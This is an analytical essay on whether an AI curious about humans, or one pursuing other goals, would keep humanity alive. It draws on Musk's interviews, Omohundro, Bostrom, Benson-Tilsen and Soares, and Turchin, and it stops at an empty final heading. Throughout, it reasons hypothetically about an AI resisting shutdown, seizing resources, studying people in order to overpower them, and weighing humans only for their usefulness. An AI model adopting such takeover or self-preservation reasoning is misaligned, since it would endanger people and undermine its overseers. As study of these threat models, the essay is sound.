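# Would an agent that wants to understand humans have a reason to preserve them?

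## What is the argument that an AI curious about humans would keep them alive?

Some people who expect AI systems to become far more capable than humans argue that an AI that wanted above all to understand the world would keep humans alive, because humans are one of the more complicated parts of the world. The best-known advocate of this idea is Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI. Critics reply that such an AI could learn as much from simulations of people, a small sample of them, or stored records. They add that it might learn more by using the matter and energy that humans take up for something else.

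Musk defended the idea at length in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe co-founder John Collison. He said that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and that anyone curious about the universe will want to know "where will humanity go?" If xAI's model Grok held to that mission, he argued, it would "care about propagating humanity into the future". Patel objected that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans seemed to be "distinct vectors". He pointed out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had excellent physicists, so a talent for finding the truth in physics does not seem to bring good values with it. He asked why an AI that was good at science would care about human consciousness.

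Musk answered that an AI that wants to understand things would rather watch humanity develop than look at rocks. He called Mars "kind of boring because it's got a bunch of rocks" and said Earth is much more interesting. Patel asked, "Are humans really the most interesting collection of atoms?" Musk said they are more interesting than rocks, but Patel replied that they are less interesting than "the thing it could turn us into".

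Patel has the stronger argument on this point. An AI able to get rid of humanity could also replace it with something else, and rocks are about the least interesting replacement it could choose. That humans are more interesting than rocks is therefore little reason to think the AI would keep them.

Musk's next answer is much stronger. He asked, "Eliminating humanity, how many robots would that get you?" Very few, he thought, and in return the AI would "lose the information associated with humanity" and would never see how humanity might have evolved. The extra robots would be identical to those it already had. Humans would therefore only need to be more interesting than whatever the AI could add to its enormous stock by taking their share of resources too, rather than the most interesting thing anyone could make out of atoms, as Patel's question supposed. Their share is small, since Earth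 receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, by the figure Musk gave Cheeky Pint.

The argument assumes that the robots would be identical, but Patel suggested that the AI could make "a million different varieties of robots". The AI would then be choosing between humans and a kind of robot it had never seen, and so trading one source of information for another. Humans might still be the better source, because a small share of resources might produce only a little novelty, but Musk did not show this.

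Patel was willing to suppose that the AI would put robots in their own star systems and keep humans on Earth, but it bothered him that humans would then live only as long as the AI wanted them to. "It just keeps us around because we're interesting," he said. Musk replied that he was trying to be realistic, since nobody should expect to control something vastly more intelligent than humans. Humans without control cannot bargain or refuse, so what happens to them depends entirely on what the AI wants.

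Musk also hedged, telling Patel that these were "only probabilities" and that Grok might not stick to its mission. He made two separate claims. The first is that an AI that really wants to understand the universe will keep humans. The second is that understanding the universe is "the best thing I can think of as a goal" for an AI. The second could be true even if the first is doubtful, provided the other candidate goals are worse. Musk didn't rely on curiosity alone, either. He said he would tell Grok "that's your daddy" and remind it to expand human consciousness. An AI that sincerely accepted this would value humans directly, so it would keep them even if the curiosity argument failed.

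### Earlier and later versions

The idea is older than xAI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, has said that AIs will stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". The qualification matters because it means the fascination could end. Schmidhuber measures curiosity by how much better an agent gets at compressing what it has observed, so an agent would have no more curiosity about a subject it had mastered.

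Musk's versions contain no such time limit. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he presented its purpose of understanding the universe as a safety measure, arguing that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because humanity is much more interesting than its absence. He may have in mind curiosity about where humanity will go, whereas Schmidhuber's argument concerns curiosity about how life works. An agent could finish understanding how life works, but humanity's future remains an open question as long as humanity keeps developing. Whether this strengthens the argument depends on how much a very capable agent would still find surprising about that future once it understood humans.

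Musk has also put the point more broadly. On the podcast Moonshots he listed truth, curiosity and a sense of beauty as the things that matter in an AI, and said that curiosity "will foster any form of sentience". That includes more than humans, so an AI that removed humans from the Earth and filled it with a hundred new sentient species would also be fostering sentience.

Musk returned to the subject in an August 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, whose podcast *The Builders* broadcast it on 20 October, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), by 快科技. Two Chinese translations word the curiosity argument differently. In Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an agent that longs to explore the world naturally regards human civilisation as a high-value sample of evolution. In TMTPost's (钛媒体) *马斯克最新访谈*, a curious AI is willing to support humanity in order to see what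 it finally becomes. The wording matters because an AI that regards humans as a sample could treat them very differently from one that supports them, but the translations differ too much to base a conclusion on any single word.

In both translations, Musk says that a humanity spread over several planets is more interesting than a universe with no humans in it. Half a year after Patel's objection, he had gone back to his argument about rocks, the weaker of his two answers.

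Musk also told Isaacson that a superintelligence would probably leave people alone, much as people leave chimpanzees alone in the forest. In TMTPost's version, he says this is because it most likely would not care about humans at all, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of an AI that supports humanity in order to watch it. In Huxiu's version, he says only that the AI may not care to *rule* humans, which does not conflict with that idea.

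Some readers doubt that human survival is Musk's main aim. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, concludes that he will be content so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. One of Musk's answers partly supports this reading. When Patel asked whether SpaceX's mission was that AIs would carry on from Mars even if something happened to the humans, Musk said yes, then added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted humans along for the ride. His attitude does not make the argument better or worse, but his answer shows that spreading intelligence and keeping humans are separate aims even for him, as Patel had said of the mission.

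### The premises

With the rhetoric taken away, the argument looks like this:

1. The agent has an epistemic goal, meaning a goal of knowing something, such as understanding, predicting or compressing data.
2. Humans serve that goal: the agent gets further with it by studying them.
3. Nothing else serves the goal better at the cost. No other use of the same resources would teach the agent more, and no substitute would teach it the same for less.
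4. So the agent keeps humans.

Whether a real AI would have an epistemic goal depends on how its developers train it. Patel also pressed Musk on this. Developers commonly reward a model when its solution to a problem passes an automatic check, and models sometimes learn to fool the check. Musk replied that "Reality is the best verifier", since a rocket engine either works or doesn't. Patel answered that an AI could be right about the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it had done. A working engine is evidence that its designer knew about engines, but it is little evidence that the designer wants to understand everything, including people.

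The argument might survive without the premise that the AI is curious about humans. An AI with quite different goals might still need to study humans, and if it needed to for long enough, nobody would have to succeed in making it curious. Understanding humans might also lead an agent to care about them. It would then keep them for their own sake, whether or not they were the most efficient source of knowledge.

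The premise that humans serve the agent's goal is probably true for some epistemic goals. If the goal is learning itself, the premise depends on whether the agent would keep finding humans worth the effort or would move on to something else. An agent that wanted to *predict* humans might not leave them as they are, because people with dull, regular lives are easier to predict than people with free and varied ones.

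Most of the dispute is about the claim that no alternative would serve the agent's goal better for the same resources. If a simulation could replace living humans, or a small sample or an archive could replace the population, the argument would fail at this step, at least for the population as a whole. But an agent cannot know today everything it will want to ask later, so keeping the original population might be worth the resources even when a good copy exists.

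The conclusion that a curious AI would keep humans is consistent with both a thriving civilisation and people living in cages. The nearest evidence on which to expect is how people treat the animals they study.

### Goals, means and intelligence

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. A woman who buys a train ticket every Friday to visit her sister will stop buying tickets if the sister moves in next door, because she wanted them only for the visits. In the curiosity argument, humans are like the tickets. The agent wants knowledge, and humans matter to it for as long as they remain the best way of getting it. Musk himself has made a similar comparison, to a boot program, which starts a computer and then has nothing left to do. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* of 2 December 2026, a report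 on his interview with the magazine *Tablet*, he thinks that humans may be no more than the boot program for a digital superintelligence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal. Two accountants may know the tax code equally well, but one may use that knowledge to catch fraud and the other to commit it. If the thesis is true, an AI does not become curious about humans just by becoming more intelligent. The goal of understanding humans has to come from somewhere else, presumably from its makers. Musk seems to accept this, since he speaks of *making sure* that the AI has the right values.

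Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals would pursue many of the same means. For example, people who want to open a bakery, tour with a band or retire at fifty might all start by saving money. For an AI, these means would include energy, computing power, knowledge and its own survival.

Musk relies on part of this argument when he says, "You can't understand the universe if you don't exist." That is true, but it only shows that the agent must survive, which is equally true of an agent that wants to make paperclips. An agent can study something that no longer exists, as palaeontologists do with dinosaurs. Getting from "the agent must survive" to "humanity must survive" therefore requires a further reason, and the only one offered is that the agent would learn things from living humans that it would not learn from their remains.

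Convergence has mixed consequences for humans. Knowledge is useful for nearly everything, so even an agent with no curiosity might want to learn about people, at least while they could still interfere with its plans. But matter and energy are also useful for nearly everything, including learning. A curious AI would want telescopes, particle colliders and computers, which take matter and energy to build.

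### How strong the reason is

Since the argument makes humans a means, the strength of the agent's reason to keep them depends on what it could do otherwise. One can define it as a difference between two plans:

strength = value of the agent's best plan that keeps humans − value of its best plan that does not

Each value is an expected value under the agent's own goals, meaning an average over possible outcomes weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Both sides use the best plan available, which rules out comparing humans with rocks, because replacing humanity with a barren planet is just one of the plans without humans and a bad one.

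Suppose an agent judges its prospects by how much knowledge it expects to gain. In this example, with invented numbers, it expects 1,000 units from studying everything in the universe except humans. Studying living humans would add 5 units, and sparing them would subtract 0.001, because the agent couldn't use the matter and energy they use.

| What else is available | Best plan with humans | Best plan without | Strength of the reason |
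|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 1,004.999 | 1,000 | 4.999 |
| A free archive that gives 4 of the 5 units | 1,004.999 | 1,004 | 0.999 |
| A simulation that gives all 5 units and costs 0.01 to run | 1,004.999 | 1,004.99 | 0.009 |
| A simulation that gives all 5 units at no cost | 1,004.999 | 1,005 | −0.001 |

Humans are equally interesting in every row, with 5 units to teach. The rows differ in how much of that the agent can learn elsewhere, and by the last row it does slightly better without humans. So being fascinating is not enough to give an agent a reason to keep them, just as a fascinating newspaper article is no reason to keep the paper once you have a good scan.

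The table also shows what is right in Musk's point about the robots. If an agent gives up almost nothing by sparing humans, living humans need to be only slightly more informative than their best substitute. Anyone who wants to defend the curiosity argument should probably argue that keeping humans requires little sacrifice and that no copy is quite perfect. This is a more modest claim than that humans are the most interesting thing in the galaxy, and much harder to refute. But it leaves humans only precariously safe, because when the agent gains and loses very little by sparing them, a small change in either amount can reverse its decision.

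An agent has some reason to keep humans alive if living humans would teach it anything it wants to know, but that reason may not be decisive. Similarly, a man who plays his piano twice a year has some reason to keep it, but he can consistently sell it when he moves into a one-room flat. The agent's reason is decisive only if keeping humans is still the best choice after it has weighed the substitutes for living humans, the other uses of the resources, any goals it has besides knowledge, and the danger that humans pose to it.

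An agent whose only goal is to learn should keep humans alive if the number in the last column is positive, provided the values already include the danger humans pose. They should include it, because humans might switch the agent off, and it would then lose everything it hopes to learn. If it put the chance of that at one in a hundred, its expected loss would be about 10 of its 1,000 units, twice what it could learn from humans. Musk's remark that one must exist in order to understand therefore counts against keeping them alive, unless the agent can protect itself by gentler means, as a very powerful agent perhaps could.

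### What the agent would be keeping

"Preserving humanity" can mean at least four things, and they differ in who is still alive afterwards.

| What the agent keeps | Who is alive | What it can still find out |
|---|---|---|
| The population | Billions of people in their own societies | What humanity does next |
| A small group | Some hundreds or thousands of people | How human bodies and minds work, and how a small community lives |
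| Running copies | No biological humans; whether the copies are people is a further question | Whatever the copies reproduce accurately |
| Records | Nobody | What somebody recorded while there were humans |

Musk's best-known sentences on the subject do not keep these separate. He told Patel that by eliminating humanity an AI would lose the information associated with it and would no longer see how humanity might evolve. Information that already exists could survive in records, but to see how humanity evolves, the agent needs a population that is still evolving, or copies good enough to stand in for it. A small group would also have a future, but a different one, with no elections of a hundred million voters and no stock exchanges. In the same conversation Musk spoke of preserving different types of consciousness, and for that a small group might be enough.

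Another of Musk's ideas is consistent with a curious AI running copies of humans. He told Patel that if the world is a simulation, whoever runs it will lose interest in dull simulations, as people do with their own: "We terminate the boring simulation." He takes this as a reason for humanity to stay interesting. But in this scenario, a curious observer who wants to watch a civilisation is satisfied with a simulated one, and ends it when it gets boring.

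The premises of the curiosity argument are much easier to grant for some of these meanings of "humans" than for others. If a complete set of records counts as "humans", it is hard to deny that humans serve an epistemic goal. But the conclusion people care about concerns the population, and an argument that starts with a looser meaning and ends with this one is invalid, even if each step sounds sensible by itself. To support that conclusion, a defender has to show that the agent can learn something from the population that it can't learn from the other three, which take fewer resources, and that the extra knowledge is worth the extra resources.

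One of Musk's recommendations would make it harder to show that a curious AI would keep humans alive. According to Huxiu's summary of his *Tablet* interview, he wants to back up human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space so that civilisation can survive a disaster on Earth. This is sensible insurance for humans, but it also means a curious AI would lose less if they were gone.

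## Would an AI with other goals still need to study humans, and for how long?

An AI that cared only about making paperclips would still need to know a lot about people, such as who could switch it off, who sells steel, and what makes a safety inspector suspicious. That need might give it a reason to keep humans alive for as long as the need lasted.

### Knowledge and resources as means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AIs of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk about the paper, gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It can't play if it is unplugged, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. Learning faster would help it play better in every later game, so it will want to improve itself,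 and it has reason to understand its own workings before changing them. It will also want space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost any goal, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts to get them.

Most of the knowledge in this example is about chess or the robot. Humans matter to it mainly because they might switch it off. Bostrom's version of the argument, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), allows for more interest in humans. He argues that better information leads to better decisions, so agents with all sorts of goals will value many kinds of information as a means to those goals. But he adds that an agent may prefer to know less if knowledge takes many resources to acquire or store, or if it can rely on somebody else's expertise. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and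 then digests part of its own brain.

An AI's wish for information is a reason to preserve humans, but its wish for resources is a reason not to. When Bostrom considers what humans would be to an AI that calculates digits of pi, he mentions no use for them as a source of information: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." He thinks such an AI might cooperate with humans while this got it more digits, but would turn on them as soon as it didn't.

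### What information about humans is worth

To compare the two, one needs to know how much an agent would gain by understanding people. Decision theorists have a formula for this. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts. If the agent has to choose an action *a*, and could first learn the answer *x* to some question, then

value of information = E_x[ max_a E(U | a, x) ] − max_a E(U | a)

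Here U measures how well things turn out by the agent's own goals, and E stands for expected value. The first term is the U the agent expects if it learns the answer and then takes the best action. The second is the U it expects if it chooses without knowing the answer. Bostrom points out that in this model the difference is never negative, and that it is zero for any information that would not change a decision.

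Suppose an AI wants to build a factory, worth 100 units to it, either by the harbour or on the moor. The local people will oppose one of the sites, and the AI has no idea which. If it chooses the site they oppose, they will stop it with probability *p*. If it chooses at random, its expected value is 100 × (1 − *p*/2) units. If it studies the people first, it can choose the site they don't oppose and get the full 100, so the study is worth 50*p* units.

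| Chance that people can stop the factory | Expected result without study | Expected result with study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the study uses 1 unit, the AI stops studying people once *p* falls below 0.02. The people are just as complicated in the last row as in the first, but what they want no longer makes any difference to the AI. Needing people's help also gives the AI a reason to study them, and that reason can end too. If the AI needs local builders, it has a reason to find out what they will work for, until it has robots that build just as well.

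An AI can also stop studying people because it has learned what it needed. Once it knows which site the people oppose, it has no more to learn about that question. Other questions will come up for as long as people can interfere, but an AI with a good general understanding of humans could answer most of them without further study.

When *p* is 0.8 in the example, the AI gains 40 units by finding out what people want. It would gain the same 40 units by making sure that they couldn't stop it, which is worse for humans, and it would then never need to ask what they want about anything else. Understanding people is also very useful for overpowering them, so an AI could study them carefully, as a general studies an enemy army, and still prefer that they didn't exist.

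The need to predict humans is not, on its own, a reason to preserve them. The agent needs to predict humans because they can affect its plans, and it could remove that need by removing them. It has a reason to keep them for information only if it can learn something from them that helps with a task other than dealing with humans.

### Curiosity and calculation

People often make useful discoveries because they were curious about something that looked useless. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that an agent could make such discoveries without becoming curious. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of someone who digs up an odd-looking patch of earth out of curiosity and finds buried treasure. An agent that only calculated the value of information could find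 the treasure too, without feeling anything, if it noticed that odd things sometimes turn out to matter and made it a policy to look into them whenever that takes little effort.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would be better than people at choosing what to investigate. Human curiosity is much older than science and often doesn't lead people to what is useful. Students, for example, tend to be bored by the mathematics of lightning, though it has far more practical value than stories about Thor. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a calculating agent wouldn't want to make itself feel curiosity. They compare this to taking a pill that makes you feel delight whenever you open a car door. You open car doors in order to drive somewhere, but after taking the pill you might stand in the car park all day opening and closing one.

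An agent that explores only as a means to another goal will eventually stop exploring. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, as tasty as possible, and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might use one galaxy and a million years to try every plausible kind. Once it expects almost no improvement from new kinds, it turns the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time. Such an agent might study humans thoroughly during the first million years, in case their knowledge could improve its cheesecake, and not study them again after that.

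Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that every AI will work like this. Training might give an AI a taste for exploring, as evolution did with humans, though they think it very unlikely to resemble human curiosity. They also suggest that an AI that started with a drive to explore might replace it with the more efficient calculation. That seems doubtful if the AI valued discovery for its own sake. In the same piece, they describe an AI that wants only titanium cubes and refuses to make itself happy, because it would then make fewer cubes. An AI that wanted discoveries could refuse to give up curiosity for the same reason. They allow for this kind of exception in a footnote.

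Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, an AI could lose its curiosity without making any mistake in reasoning. But *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* is mainly a response to people who expect any agent that is intelligent enough to become curious on its own, and it succeeds as a response to them. An AI whose developers had made it value learning for its own sake would be a different case.

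### When would a powerful agent leave humans alone?

Perhaps an agent that had finished with humans would simply ignore them. To find out when it would, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a simple mathematical model. In this model the universe consists of separate regions, which could stand for the Earth, the asteroid belt and so on. Each region is in some state, and at every step the agent chooses an action for each of them. It also has a stock of resources, such as energy, matter or technology. It divides these among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. At the end the agent gives each region a score and adds up the scores:

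U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where s₁ is the final state of region 1, and so on. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score whatever happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent will often take resources from a region even if it is indifferent to what happens there. They call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything it uses and produces something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually produce more energy than it takes to make them. Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where humans live, a cheap lunch is available there, and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. Then every optimal plan includes taking resources from the human region.

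A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about what happens to the region. If Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores it could give the region, it will still take resources there whenever

best result elsewhere with the proceeds − best result elsewhere without them > Δ

In this model, an agent is therefore sure to leave humans alone only if taking their resources uses up more than it yields, if the agent has no use for what it would gain, or if it cares enough about the region to give up that gain.

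An agent may not preserve what humans value even if it cares about the region they live in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of a "Bit Universe", in which every region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a digit, which gives it a unit of energy but permanently scrambles that place, or spend a unit of energy to flip a digit. It values ones, and values them more in some regions than in others. If it places no value on ones in the human region, and there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere, it burns all the digits there or all but one. If it does value them, it burns the digits there or turns them into ones, leaving at most one zero. In both cases, hardly anything remains of the pattern the humans preferred.

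These results are less bad for humans than they sound. The theorems show only that the agent will take something from the human region, which it could do by trading with people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this, but expect the agent to trade only while it gains more that way than by force. Their definition of a resource also seems broad enough to include information, which the agent could gather by watching people. If information does count, the agent would spare humans who kept supplying useful information if that information was worth more to it than what it could get by stripping their planet.

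Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can't show whether an AI with other goals would need to study humans, because the agent in it already knows how every action will turn out, so information has no value to it. They say that an agent with limited knowledge might have further convergent goals, and they mention information about logical truths that are hard to compute, which is quite different from information about humans.

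### How little would it take?

An agent would seem to gain very little by taking humans' resources, compared with everything else it could get. Alexey Turchin, who wrote *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) to persuade AIs to spare humanity, estimates that keeping everyone alive in space stations would take about 10 tons of material per person. In total, that is less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system. A commenter on the post *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. If these figures are roughly right, even a very small Δ could be enough, and so could a very small value from anything the agent learns from people.

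Benson-Tilsen and Soares object that an agent would still have reason to take a small amount of energy even if it could find far more elsewhere. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on an average square metre hold roughly another 100 million joules. Someone who thinks the agent would leave humans alone has to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking this energy.

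An AI that spared humans would have to give up time as well as the matter they use. The same commenter thinks that developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so the AI would have to slow down to keep people alive. Turchin agrees that the whole Earth might be doomed if an AI were in a hurry to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects most of a star's light. He suggests that moving everybody into space stations would take few resources, though this would save the population without preserving the Earth.

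Humans could also be a danger to the AI. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people might build a rival superintelligence, and that killing them would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. Turchin replies that an attempt at mass killing would provoke resistance and make people more likely to switch the AI off. He thinks the AI would do better to trade with people until it had defences that no human weapon could break. This seems right for an AI that people could still defeat. But once its defences were finished, the AI would lose its best reason for treating people well, which is the danger they pose. Tolerating them would then take few resources, but they would be of little use to it.

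An AI might not give up even a small amount of resources to preserve something useless to it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a personal guess of around 25% for the chance that an AI takeover would end in human extinction. But it predicts that everyone would die if the AIs held effectively all the power, did not care about humans and had no outside incentive to keep them alive. Such AIs would need another reason to preserve humans, such as the information they could get from studying them.

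### Do such different agents really want the same things?

The argument so far assumes that almost any agent would want information and resources, but some philosophers think this convergence is weaker than Omohundro and Bostrom suppose.

One argument for convergence relies on counting. Suppose that there are four possible futures, and that an agent is equally likely to rank them in any order. Three of them begin with sparing humans today and one begins with killing them, so the odds are three to one that the agent's favourite begins with sparing them. But in one of those three futures the agent may kill everybody next year. The odds also depend on which futures are counted. If the matter in human bodies and cities would let the agent reach a hundred further futures, the same reasoning would favour killing people now.

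The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines this kind of reasoning in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires nobody knows. Commenting on a draft of the paper, he explained that Sia is somewhat biased towards actions that give her more choices later, because more of her possible plans begin with them. But she is also somewhat biased against these actions, because they leave more to chance. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the case under discussion.

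One of Sia's two biases favors preserving humans, and the other favors getting rid of them. Keeping people alive preserves her options for what to do with them later. But billions of people with their own plans leave a great deal to chance, and an empty planet is much easier to predict. Turchin appeals to the first consideration when he says that an AI that kills humanity loses options it can't recover, while one that waits can always kill people later. He doesn't give enough weight to the second, though human unpredictability would matter much less to the AI if it were already invulnerable, as he recommends.

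David Thorstad makes a different criticism in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He argues that even if power would help many agents achieve their goals, it doesn't follow that they will pursue it. Most people would get more of what they want if they spoke Mandarin, yet most who don't speak it never try to learn. Likewise, information about humans might be useful for nearly every goal and still not be worth the effort for most agents.

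Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that two leading accounts do not give Bostrom what he needs. On one of them, roughly, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. By that standard, learning almost any fact about humans might promote making paperclips, since it might raise the chance of success by one in a trillion. That standard is too weak to predict what the agent would do, so we have to return to the value of information and ask how large the benefit is.

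If these criticisms succeed, there is less reason to expect an AI either to seize the Earth's resources or to study the people living there. What happens to humans would then depend on the AI's particular goals, and it would be as hard to defend the claim that almost any AI would need humans as the claim that almost any AI would kill them.

### Reasons that might last longer

Some people think humans would remain useful to an AI for other purposes. In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Brennan-Marquez compares humans to bees. People could probably wipe out bees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops. An AI might similarly keep humans because they are useful, or in case they become useful. Brennan-Marquez accepts that this could resemble domestication, but argues that domestication isn't always a catastrophe for the animal.

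The comparison is partly fair, but farmers protect bees because they have no replacement that is as good and as cheap. They kept millions of draught horses until they could buy tractors. Whether humans would be more like the bees or the horses depends on whether they could do anything for a superintelligence that it couldn't soon do better itself. Turchin lists some possibilities.

| Use for humans | What could end it | What the agent has to keep |
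|---|---|---|
| Work, such as sorting rubbish | Machines that do it more cheaply | Some workers, for a time |
| Human brains as computers | Better computers | Some living brains, for a time |
| Uploaded minds as parts of the AI | Better software | Running copies |
| The information that each person holds | A complete enough record | Records |
| Evidence about aliens and their AIs | Knowing enough about aliens, or knowing that there are none | Depends on how much it can learn from records |

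Practical uses are the weakest reason to keep humans, as Turchin partly concedes. He admits that nanotechnology could surely sort rubbish more efficiently than people can. He also thinks an AI that had once used people as workers might later regard them as a kind of garbage. People might then survive for quite a long time, but only because killing them would take more effort than their atoms were worth.

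Turchin also suggests that an AI could trade with aliens, who might value information about humans, and that it could later discover uses nobody has thought of. The second argument also opens *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023), an open letter by Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and a fourth author that builds on Turchin's work. One commenter, replying as an AI that cared nothing for humans, wrote that it would probably keep some around while it was unsure whether they would be useful, but would eventually work out the best strategy. The commenter warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". A reply to the letter accepts some of its arguments as valid reasons to keep some humans, but denies that they require anything like the present number.

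Evidence about aliens is the most promising item on Turchin's list, because information about humans would help an agent with something other than understanding humans. The agent might want it for as long as it could still meet aliens or their AIs. Humans are the only species known to have evolved and then developed advanced technology, and an AI that planned to spread through the galaxy would want to know how often such species arise, what they are like and what kinds of AI they build. Turchin proposes that it would study this by running simulations of the human past. The simulations might help it to solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens in such a large and old universe, and to predict the AIs it might have to fight or bargain with.

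But a single example can teach an agent only so much. Suppose that it wants to predict some trait of the next technological species it meets, such as how readily it goes to war, measured on a numerical scale. Suppose also that its uncertainties follow bell curves. It does not know the average for all such species, and this uncertainty has a variance (the average squared error) of *V*. Individual species differ from the average with variance *S*. The agent can measure the trait in humans with an error of variance *e*. After it has done so, its uncertainty about the next species is

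V(S + e) / (V + S + e) + S

Suppose V = 100 and S = 25, both invented numbers. The agent's uncertainty is 125 before it studies humans and 45 after it measures them perfectly. Good records, with an error variance of 1, reduce it to about 45.6, which is more than 99% of the benefit of perfect knowledge. Even poor records, with an error variance of 25, give about 83% of that benefit. No amount of further study of humans would bring the uncertainty below 45, because what remains is uncertainty about how much other species differ from them. The agent would do far better to find a second species or let one evolve.

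Most of what the agent wants to know in this case has also happened already. Humans evolved, invented writing and science, and built an AI, and the evidence is in libraries, fossils, DNA and people's memories. From then on, humans would be living beside a superintelligence, so watching them would teach it less and less about what a species does when left to itself. Turchin himself writes that if an AI has to kill humanity, it should at least freeze or scan people's brains first so that it could bring them back later. An agent interested only in how technological species arise might find the scans sufficient.

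An AI could still learn from living humans how an evolved species behaves once it has to share the world with a superintelligence. No record from before the AI existed could show this, and an AI that expected to meet living aliens would have good reason to want to know it. But it wouldn't need all eight billion people, and after a few centuries of watching them it would probably have learned most of what they could teach it about this.

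## Does understanding humans lead an agent to care about them?

An agent that keeps humans only for information will give them up if it finds a source that takes fewer resources. If studying humans led the agent to value them for their own sake, it wouldn't accept such a substitute, just as a mother wouldn't exchange her son for an accurate film of him, however much she could learn from it.

An agent wouldn't have to value humans much to keep them. In the numerical example near the start, an agent with a perfect simulation that required no resources did better without humans, but only by 0.001 units. If it had come to value living humans at even 0.01 units, apart from anything they taught it, it would have kept them.

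### Knowing what people want

Bostrom draws some support for the orthogonality thesis from David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. An accurate model of what humans want is a set of beliefs. If Hume was right, an agent could know perfectly what people want and have no motive to give it to them. A burglar may know exactly how much a widow loves her wedding ring and use that knowledge to guess where she hides it.

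Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. The agent might have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. Its mind might even be so alien that it contains nothing like beliefs and desires. Bostrom also uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so an irrational agent can still be intelligent. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way but doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, including scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

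Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence* (2013), concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can have almost any other goal. He argues that anyone who denies this must believe that, for some goals, a society could fail to build an agent that pursues them efficiently even after spending a million years and huge resources trying.

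Armstrong also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that answers questions accurately. Suppose somebody connects one to an ordinary AI that wants to sell as many cigarettes as possible. The ordinary AI asks the oracle how people would respond to each of its plans, and chooses the plan that would sell the most. Together the two have a superhuman understanding of people and use it to sell them cigarettes. Someone who thinks that understanding leads to caring could reply that the oracle would refuse to help. But that would mean nobody could build an oracle that simply answered, and it is hard to see what would stop them.

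These arguments are about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fairly criticizes people for treating the possibility of an uncaring superintelligence as if it showed that one was likely. A man could live with a dog for ten years and feel nothing for it, but most people would grow fond of the dog. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the orthogonality thesis more cautiously, as the claim that high intelligence doesn't guarantee that an AI will have any particular final goal. That refutes the view that an agent that understood humans would *have* to care about them, but it doesn't show whether the AIs that people actually build would tend to care.

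*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation of intelligence from values unrealistic, because intelligence evolved to serve organisms' needs, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of organisms, but it doesn't show that an organism that learns about humans will care about them. A mosquito, for example, needs to know about humans only to find their blood.

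### Could it see that killing is wrong and not mind?

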